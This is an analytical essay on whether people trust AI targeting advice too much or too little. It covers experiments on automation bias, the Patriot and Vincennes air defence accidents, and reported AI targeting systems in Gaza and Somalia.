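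To measure whether users trust advice too much or too little, a researcher has to know what they thought before they saw it. If an officer has already identified a vehicle as a launcher and the software agrees, her approval doesn't show whether she trusts it. Researchers learn more from cases where the two disagree. She relied on the software too much if she dropped a correct answer for its wrong one, and too little if she kept a wrong answer when its advice was correct.

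### When does human review reduce errors?

A human reviewer adds errors as well as removing them, so she helps only if she removes more than she adds. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *c* the share of wrong advice that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of right advice that she rejects.

Without review, the error rate is 1 − *a*. With review, two kinds of error remain: wrong advice that she misses, (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*), and right advice that she rejects, *r* × *a*. Review reduces the total only if

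*c*(1 − *a*) > *r* × *a*

Her review reduces errors only if she catches more wrong recommendations than she rejects right ones. In the example above, accepting everything would produce 100 errors, and her review brings this down to 85 (40 wrong recommendations accepted and 45 targets missed). If she caught only 30 per cent of the wrong recommendations, 70 would get through, and with the 45 missed targets the total would be 115, which is more than the force would make without her.

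The condition becomes harder to meet as the system improves, because there is less wrong advice to catch and more right advice to reject by mistake. The next table shows the smallest share of wrong advice a reviewer must catch to meet it if she rejects 5 per cent of right advice. A wrongful strike counts as much as a missed target in the middle column and ten times as much in the last column.

| System accuracy | Share to catch, errors equal | Share to catch, wrongful strike ten times worse |
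|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 2% |
| 90% | 45% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | Impossible | 49.5% |

If the two errors count equally, this reviewer cannot improve on a system that is 99 per cent accurate. Even if she caught all 10 errors in 1,000 nominations, she would reject about 50 sound ones. If accepting a bad nomination counts ten times as much as rejecting a sound one, her review is worthwhile again. Review also becomes worthwhile for the reviewer who caught only 30 per cent of errors when the system was 90 per cent accurate. Accepting everything would incur 1,000 penalty points (100 × 10), while her review would incur 745 (70 × 10 + 45).

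The argument for human review therefore rests partly on a judgement about how much worse it is to kill the wrong people than to miss a target. The number ten is only an illustration. The formula leaves out the time that review takes and does not address whether the law permits review to lapse. But it does show that the claim "a human checks every target" is incomplete without estimates of *c* and *r*.

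### Nine thousand civilians and an aircraft

Few researchers have tried to measure reliance on AI in a military task. The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, based on the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They practised five times with feedback and then did ten real rounds.

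After each answer, participants usually received a second opinion and could change their minds. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong regardless of how well tested the adviser was said to be.

Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers. How often they switched on an AI's advice depended on their background in AI, measured by their knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated probability of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

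People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. Participants also judged humans and machines by different standards, following the human most when advisers were well tested but preferring the AI when they were untested.

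However, the curve describes reliance better than bias, because the 25 per cent in the middle may include many people who were right to switch their answers. Among participants who had done badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn looked at changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. The share of these changes that were improvements rose from about 50 per cent for people with little AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. AI background may not explain this rise, since people who know a lot about AI may differ from others in ways that the survey did not record.

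### West Point cadets

In May 2025 the same team, with a colleague at the US Military Academy at West Point, gave 236 cadets the identical task. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The paper considered both that officers might defer to machines because they expect to fight at high speed and that their training might instead make them more discerning.

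The researchers measured bias using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice by comparing the picture with the guide. They counted it as automation bias when a participant switched to wrong AI advice, and as algorithm aversion when a participant failed to switch to correct AI advice.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
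| Did not switch when advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of switching when advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and fourth rows differ because they have different denominators. The 516 and 1,592 trials appear to be all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. (For 236 cadets with five easy rounds each and AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, the expected number is 519.) If the advice was wrong in half of these trials, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 258, or 7.8 per cent, and the same calculation for the public gives 18.0 per cent. Both figures are close to the adjusted rates, which come from a statistical model of the trials with wrong advice that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The model's 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and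 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public.

On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also paid more attention to what they were told about the adviser. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it was not, while the public switched about equally often either way. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets.

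Kahn and colleagues regard this as better calibration, and paying attention to testing is a good habit when the description is true. In this experiment the description was only a label, since the "well-tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. A soldier who has learned to respond to claims about testing can still be misled by a supplier who exaggerates them.

Cadets were more excited about AI than the public was and saw more benefits in it, but they were also more likely to call it dangerous. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people. In the matched public group, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points.

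### How far do the cadet results reach?

The figure of about 44 per cent for algorithm aversion is questionable because Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only when a cadet switches to it. A cadet who correctly called the aircraft hostile, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would therefore count as having rejected correct advice. In the text, they refer to advice that contradicted the first answer, but their totals are too large to have excluded cases of agreement.

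If we again assume that half the trials had correct advice, 229 of 258 would mean that cadets "rejected" it 89 per cent of the time, which is implausible. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly. If they did as well in the easy rounds, about 199 of their 258 first answers already matched the advice, and only about 30 of the 229 cases were real refusals of correct advice. This estimate is rough because the easy rounds had a time limit and the practice rounds did not. The appendix does not separate the trials by first answer, so nobody can calculate the true figure from the published tables.

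Kahn and colleagues found that aversion was far more common than automation bias among both cadets and civilians, and that the two groups did not differ in aversion. Neither comparison is reliable while the aversion count includes people who agreed with the AI from the start. The count of people who correctly rejected wrong advice has a similar flaw, since it would include people who had made the same mistake as the AI and kept their answer. The finding about automation bias still holds, because a person who switches to a wrong answer must first have given the right one.

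There are other reasons for caution about that finding:

- The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft does not depend on such changes, but willingness to believe an AI might.
- The cadets volunteered, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. Of 529 who received the invitation, 236 completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than those who did not.
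- The comparison group came from nine countries and was 43 per cent male, compared with 72 per cent of the cadets. Nationality, which the model did not adjust for, could explain part of the gap.
- Only 20 cadet trials ended in a switch to wrong advice, so a few more would noticeably change the rate.

The groups also differed in skill. The public averaged 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take a second opinion, even a fallible one. The gap between the groups remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, but that adjustment cannot show what the civilians would have done if they had been as skilled as the cadets.

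The experiment also measured only errors of commission (acting on wrong advice). Participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers, so the results could not include errors of omission (missing what the system did not flag). Doctors are known to make both kinds of error. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants acted on incorrect alerts and also missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert, though correct alerts greatly reduced their errors. The cadets' results don't show how often they would notice an omission in targeting, such as a school that the software left off the map.

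Kahn and colleagues compared two existing groups and did not train anyone, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove West Point's teaching caused the difference. Still, the result counts against the idea that military people inevitably defer to machines.

### Reversing a decision to kill

Participants deferred far more in another pair of experiments, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). They played the operator of an armed drone and saw eight images in succession, each shown for 650 milliseconds with a symbol marking it as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

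A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the identification and decided whether to fire a missile. The first experiment involved 135 people from a university sample. Some met a life-sized humanoid robot in person and others saw it projected on a screen. The second recruited 423 people online, and for some of them the adviser was a plain machine that answered in a text box.

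When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. They reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 and 66.7 per cent of cases, respectively. In the first experiment, the accuracy of their identifications fell from 72.1 per cent initially to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

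The robot's appearance made little difference. Even with the text-box machine, participants reversed 65.1 per cent of their identifications when it disagreed. Appearance mattered less than how intelligent participants thought the adviser was and how confident they were in their own identifications. In the first experiment, participants who changed their identifications had started with an average confidence of about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept them. Participants were less readily persuaded to kill people they had first identified as civilians than to spare people they had first identified as enemies.

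Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and given the robot's real accuracy it clearly was. Deferring made more sense from the participants' point of view. The target's symbol had disappeared, they had no way to check, and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. In the second experiment they rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and anyone who believed that would sensibly defer. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, but not how often.

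The researchers say that the task was not meant to resemble real military target identification, and none of the results come from a military sample. The experiments are better evidence of what people do when their own information is poor and they don't know the adviser's record. An officer who has ninety seconds to decide and no second source may be in a similar position.

### Does a reliable system make its users less careful?

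Holbrook's robot was useless, but a good system may cause a different problem. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed research on automation bias, much of it from medicine. Kahn and colleagues quote the review as saying that studies had consistently found more automation bias errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is likely because people stop checking when they almost never find a mistake.

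Trust in AI advice can form quickly. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Very experienced readers did a good deal better, falling from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, but they still misjudged more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

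The very experienced readers caught a little under half of the wrong suggestions, and the inexperienced ones caught about a fifth. Under the formula for useful review, if a system is 90 per cent accurate, a reviewer rejects 5 per cent of its right advice, and both errors count equally, the reviewer must catch 45 per cent of the wrong suggestions to break even. Only the very experienced readers would have barely reached that level.

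In the formula, *a* and *c* are independent, but if people check less as a system improves, *c* falls when *a* rises. Suppose a system is 90 per cent accurate and reviewers catch 60 per cent of its errors. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong and 40 of those get through. The developer then halves the error rate, and the reviewers, who now see fewer mistakes, catch only 20 per cent of the remaining 50. Forty wrong recommendations still get through, so the improvement in the software has prevented no wrongful strikes.

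Nobody has shown that the decline is that steep in targeting. Lyell and Coiera describe the literature as fragmented, and few of the studies they reviewed reported a statistical comparison with a control group. They found automation bias mainly in diagnostic tasks where the advice was hard to verify, which suggests that the effort of checking matters as well as the system's record. A better system might also save lives even if people review its advice less carefully. If the catch rate in the example had fallen only to 40 per cent, 30 errors would have got through instead of 40.

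### Israeli soldiers who preferred human advice

The largest experiment on military personnel suggests that users trust the advice too little. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and used it in two experiments. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion among the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part, especially where the expected collateral damage was high.

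Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike if the information came from human intelligence officers than if it came from a decision support system. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. He complains that legal and ethical scholars have so often repeated the claim that people rubber-stamp AI recommendations that it may become conventional wisdom without being tested. He also stresses that his is a single study with clear limitations.

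The experiment seriously challenges the assumption that automation bias affects targeting, but a preference for human advice shows only which source soldiers trust more. A soldier who trusts both sources too much, and the human one slightly more, would appear averse to the algorithm. Researchers would need to know which of the software's recommendations were wrong, and how often soldiers approved them, to tell whether soldiers rely on it too much.

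Greater caution when many civilians are at risk may not be a bias either. In the earlier warehouse calculation, the probability a commander needed before striking rose from 80 to 90 per cent as the possible harm grew. Suppose she thinks a human report makes a target 92 per cent likely and a software report makes it 87 per cent likely. She would approve both strikes at the lower threshold, but only the one based on the human report at the higher threshold. So a small difference in how much she trusts the two sources could produce a large difference in approvals when the stakes rise. This counts as aversion only if she underestimates the software's reliability.

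It is also unclear whether extra detail helped. More information made participants as willing to act on the software's advice as on human officers' advice, which is an improvement if the software's advice was good. According to the abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation. But in the medical experiments, explanations made wrong advice more persuasive, so the deciding test would be whether soldiers given more detail rejected more of the wrong targets.

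Smaller studies also suggest that people hesitate to follow machines on moral questions. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants received advice on military dilemmas from a robot or a human. Several doubted that the robot understood right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None reported following the robot blindly. But people cannot reliably report what influenced them, so their behaviour is better evidence than their explanations. A simulation study published by the Australian Army Research Centre did monitor behaviour, and its findings suggest that users sometimes disregard a decision support system's data entirely.

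### What officers say they would trust

Surveys can reach senior officers who would be hard to recruit for a long experiment. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). He used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems with randomly varied features, to estimate how much each feature affects their judgments.

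Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when a person kept some control and when there was international oversight. They tried to balance harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission, which Lushenko takes as evidence against the claim that military people defer to machines uncritically. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier summary of his survey work, reports that service members questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war with a near-peer adversary.

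Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. His survey records what officers say about that decision, but it does not test how they respond to correct and incorrect recommendations. An officer might demand strict oversight in a questionnaire and still approve 50 targets in a row on a busy night. Features that raise trust, such as oversight, could also lead officers to check less, because they may relax if someone else is supervising the system. Oversight can improve a system overall, but it does not guarantee that any particular output is right.

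### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Horowitz and Kahn's curve shows how often people changed their answers, the cadet study measures how often cadets changed to a wrong answer, the Israeli study compares approvals of human and machine advice, and Lushenko asks for opinions. The same officer could express scepticism in a questionnaire, prefer human advice to machine advice, and still accept too many wrong recommendations from both.

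Whether people can check the advice probably explains much of the remaining difference in how often they defer to it. Participants rarely deferred in the easy aircraft rounds, where they could compare the evidence on the screen with the guide, but mostly did in the drone task, where the symbol had vanished. Within each experiment, less confident or less skilled participants also deferred more often. On this evidence, an officer who can open the original images and phone records should be harder to mislead than one who sees only a score, whatever either of them thinks about AI.

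Trust also depends on the kind of question. Identifying an aircraft or reading a mammogram is a perceptual task, and people may readily believe that a computer does it better. Approving a strike that could kill civilians is also a moral decision, and here the Israeli soldiers and the participants in the robot study were reluctant to defer to the machine. Real targeting involves both. An officer may insist on judging proportionality herself yet accept without question the software's estimate that four people are in the building.

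The biggest difference between the laboratory and a headquarters is how much experience people have with the system. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, and Holbrook's participants made 12 decisions. Neither group had time to get used to a system that was nearly always right. If researchers had tested the US artillery targeter on his first day with the software, when he was still a sceptic, they would probably have recorded algorithm aversion. To observe how such scepticism fades, researchers would have to follow the same soldiers for months and plant occasional errors among thousands of sound recommendations.

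## What do air defence accidents show about reliance on automation?

Unlike the laboratory participants, air defence crews have long experience of software that is usually right, and their accidents are unusually well documented. US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. There is fairly good evidence that the Patriot crews trusted their system too much. The official inquiry into the *Vincennes* only partly supports the usual claim that its crew trusted their system too little.

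### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Army sent Patriot to the war to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Early on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the Patriot crew saw the symbol for one heading straight at them. An identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, got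 no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

The board listed eight contributory factors, several of which had removed a chance to catch the mistake:

- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and lacked a wider picture of the airspace.
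- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. (These would have helped only if the fault had left that mode working.)
- Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms.

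If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command nevertheless found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), because the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. This is compatible with the findings of the RAF board, which largely criticised those procedures and rules.

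The crew had formal authority, but they had little time and almost no information from outside the battery. Not firing was also dangerous, because a real missile might have killed them. A fully automatic battery would probably have fired too, given the same symbol and no IFF reply.

On 2 April a battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified the air defence headquarters, which also designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. This account comes from Central Command's summary, quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database. The pilot died. The headquarters did not catch the battery's error, perhaps because both teams were relying on the same radar data.

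In a third incident, the pilot of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The incident provides little evidence about reliance on Patriot's advice.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. It quotes a researcher who called such a system "de facto a fully automated system" when its operators are poorly trained.

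### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not the 2003 Iraq war. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

Only about one sortie in 20,500 ended with Patriot shooting down a friendly aircraft. But two of the 11 objects that Patriot engaged in these figures, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft; the other nine were missiles. A crew would have learned from routine experience that mistakes were extremely rare. When a missile symbol appeared, however, they needed to know how often such symbols were wrong, and that rate was much higher. Most of the people on the earlier list of suspected fighters were innocent for the same statistical reason.

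The board also criticised the main encrypted IFF mode, which had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and the weak data links between air defence systems. It recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. However, it cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had "atrophied". The briefing attributed this loss of skill to narrow training, not to automation itself.

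### What did Aegis show the crew of the *Vincennes*?

According to the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which used the ship's data tapes, gives a different account.

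On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, and the gunboats took up much of his attention during that time.

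| | What the captain's team told him | What the Aegis data held |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft type | Iranian F-14 fighter | No type; an operator had entered "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| IFF signal | Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s | Mode III only, code 6760 |
| Altitude | Descending | Climbing steadily, to about 12,950 feet when the ship fired |

The F-14 label began when one operator briefly saw a Mode II code on a separate IFF device and another then attached "F-14" to the track on the large screen. The first operator had pointed the device at the airfield, and its search area did not move with the aircraft he was tracking, so the code may have come from a military plane on the ground. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* presents this explanation as fact, but the inquiry treated it only as plausible.

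The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air defence adviser passed this on without checking his own console. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure of what is happening misperceives information that doesn't fit.

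The display made these errors harder to catch. The large screen could not show altitude in real time, and it drew the 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line. The airliner was inside the corridor but three or four miles from its centre, which Rogers considered unusual for a commercial flight.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data, which supports the claim that the crew relied on the system too little. But Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to reject. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the system was "never advertised" as able to identify aircraft types. The Mode III code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian either, because Iranian military aircraft also used that mode.

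The crew's trust in one another explains more than distrust of the machine does. The adviser testified that he had no reason to doubt colleagues who had been reliable before. Three others supported the report of a descent, but Crowe was unsure whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

Other people judged the aircraft correctly. One officer on the *Vincennes* said "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. On USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away that was not in the gun battle, two crew members recalled identifying a civilian flight. The frigate's captain also concluded that the aircraft was no threat to his ship.

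Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings. Both considered the decision to fire reasonable given the information Rogers had, though they were judging members of their own military.

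The recordings corrected Crowe's first public account as well as the crew's memories. He had said that the aircraft was fast, diving and outside its corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes. But although investigators knew what data the ship held, they could not recover which of it Rogers and two of his senior officers had called up on their own consoles.

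### How the Army and the Navy used similar systems

Patriot and Aegis both let operators identify and engage targets by hand, approve engagements against threats the software has identified, or let the system fire unless someone stops it. Kahn and colleagues compared how the US Army and Navy used these options.

| | Army (Patriot) | Navy (Aegis) |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Automatic engagement by default, under 2002 guidance | A preference for human decisions |
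| Identifying aircraft | Mostly left to the software | Several qualified sailors, who can work by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Rote drills that encouraged speed and trust | Warnings that equipment such as IFF can fail |
| Responsibility | Formally the operator's, but in practice ceded to the machine | Placed explicitly on the sailors on watch |

They infer that an organisation can build automation bias into its rules and training, even when another organisation uses similar technology differently. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War strengthened its operators' trust in the system. They cite the *Vincennes* as evidence that favouring human decisions does not remove the risk, especially under extreme stress. They recommend that armed forces review their policies regularly and update them as the technology changes.

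The first inference is convincing for the Army, because the RAF board and the Defense Science Board criticised how crews learned to use Patriot. It is less convincing for the Navy, because the training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* accident, and may reflect lessons from it. The manual also instructs sailors to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get a correct IFF reply, so doubting the equipment did not necessarily make a crew slower to fire.

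The two services also had different jobs. Patriot crews expected ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to decide, while the *Vincennes* operated beneath busy commercial air routes. A handful of accidents across two services are too few to show which approach is safer.

Involving more people did not guarantee more checking, either. Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to the seat beside him, and a less experienced officer took that officer's usual post. Crist thought this removed a double check on the reports.

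### How far do the accidents apply to AI DSS?

AI decision support systems can put their users in a similar position to Patriot crews, who saw a conclusion on a screen, as an officer does when a score and a label appear beside a building. The crews had little time and had learned to trust a system with a good record. Real threats were rare compared with harmless traffic. The accidents also fit the laboratory finding that people defer more when they cannot check the advice.

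Several differences make mistakes harder to detect with AI DSS. Patriot followed criteria that people had written, so the RAF board could identify them as too broad, whereas a neural network has no such list to inspect. Air defence is also a narrow task in which aircraft with working transponders can answer a query, while civilians on the ground carry nothing comparable. Air defence crews also often discover their mistakes quickly. US commanders learned on the day of the shootdown that an airliner was overdue at Dubai, but an analyst who nominates the wrong person may never find out.

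AI DSS usually have an advantage over air defence systems because their users face a less immediate threat. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, whereas an officer reviewing a warehouse as a possible target can often wait for more evidence.

These cases do not show how often crews wrongly rely on automation. If Patriot crews saw two false missile symbols during the war and fired at both, they would have caught none of the system's errors. If they saw 200 and rejected 198, they would have caught 99 per cent. Two shootdowns are consistent with either rate, and the true rate is hard to establish because investigators examine accidents much more closely than occasions when a crew correctly holds fire.

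Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea and that both pilots ejected safely. Another accident like this adds little to an estimate of how well crews supervise air defence systems. To make that estimate, an armed force would have to record the false alarms that crews rejected as well as those they acted on.

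## What do Gaza, Somalia and Iran show about AI-assisted targeting?

Official inquiries into the Patriot and *Vincennes* shootdowns published much of what went wrong. Nothing comparable is public about the AI decision support systems that Israel has used in Gaza and the United States has used in Somalia, Syria and Iran. Outsiders know about these systems from official statements, satellite images, casualty counts, and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. The anonymous officials often know the most, but readers cannot judge their motives or how much they saw.

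### Gaza: Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

The Israeli military has publicly described Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), software that recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In a November 2023 statement on its website, the military said the software automatically extracts intelligence and gives an analyst a recommendation. The stated goal was a complete match between that recommendation and the analyst's own identification of the target. This would happen if the software were always right, but also if analysts always agreed with it.

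Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, gave the best-known output figure. He told the news site Ynet that staff used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that the machine produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021, and the military attacked half of them. Analysts may have rejected the other half, or there may have been too few aircraft to strike them. Neither the number of targets produced nor the share attacked measures how many were valid.

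Most of what the public knows about Lavender, a system that recommended people as targets, comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, based on signs such as frequently changing phones. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 10 per cent were errors. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the military let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

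Another program, Where's Daddy, tracked the people on the list and alerted officers when one entered his family home. The air force often bombed him there at night. Hours could pass between the alert and the bomb, so he might have left while his family was still inside. The officers also said that their commanders accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders.

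If the sample was representative, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. But the staff who checked the sample presumably relied on their own agency's records, which could contain the same mistakes. The size of the list also depended on the threshold, and an error rate measured at one threshold does not apply to a lower one. One officer told Abraham that when the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

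A 20-second check of this kind could catch very few errors. The officers regarded a woman on the list as an obvious mistake, because Hamas's armed wing has no women, but they would miss a man who was wrongly marked. At that speed, 20 reviewers could check all 37,000 names in one 12-hour shift, while at forty minutes per name they would need about 103 days.

The Israeli military disputes this account. In statements in April 2024, it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

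The two sides disagree less about the software than about how officers used it. A database can also score people, and officers under pressure may skip an examination that a directive requires. Nadibaidze's suggestion that the military built these systems as databases but used them to validate targets would fit both accounts. Logs of how long each review took and how often officers rejected the target could settle much of the dispute, but the military has not published any.

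### Hurried officers or permissive rules?

In December 2024 the Washington Post reported that the military had once required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. Commanders also accepted far more civilian deaths per strike than in earlier wars. Kahn and her co-authors take this reporting as a sign that thresholds set by commanders explain more of the harm than hurried operators do. The 20-second claim had encouraged the view that hurried officers who trusted the software too much were to blame.

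Suppose Lavender produces 1,000 nominations, each supported by at least one human report, and 400 of them have a second. Only those 400 would qualify under the old rule, but all 1,000 would under the new one. An officer with no automation bias, who reads every file carefully and applies the rule faithfully, would therefore approve 600 more people than before.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. More time and better training would help an officer who misses errors, but would change little if the rules allow the strike anyway. The explanations do overlap, because a lower threshold produces a longer list, which leaves less time for each name. The Post also quoted a soldier who said that poorly trained troops in one division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. If so, some officers were not applying even the looser rule. The evidence for the role of thresholds,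 like the evidence for the 20 seconds, comes largely from unnamed people and is no firmer.

### Somalia: did civilian harm rise because of Maven?

Computer vision from Project Maven reached the US base at Baledogle in Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book on the programme. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty monitor Airwars, compares civilian harm before and after that date. The Intercept published the same article in November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

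Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. The table gives its counts for two years on either side of Maven's arrival, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
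| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19.

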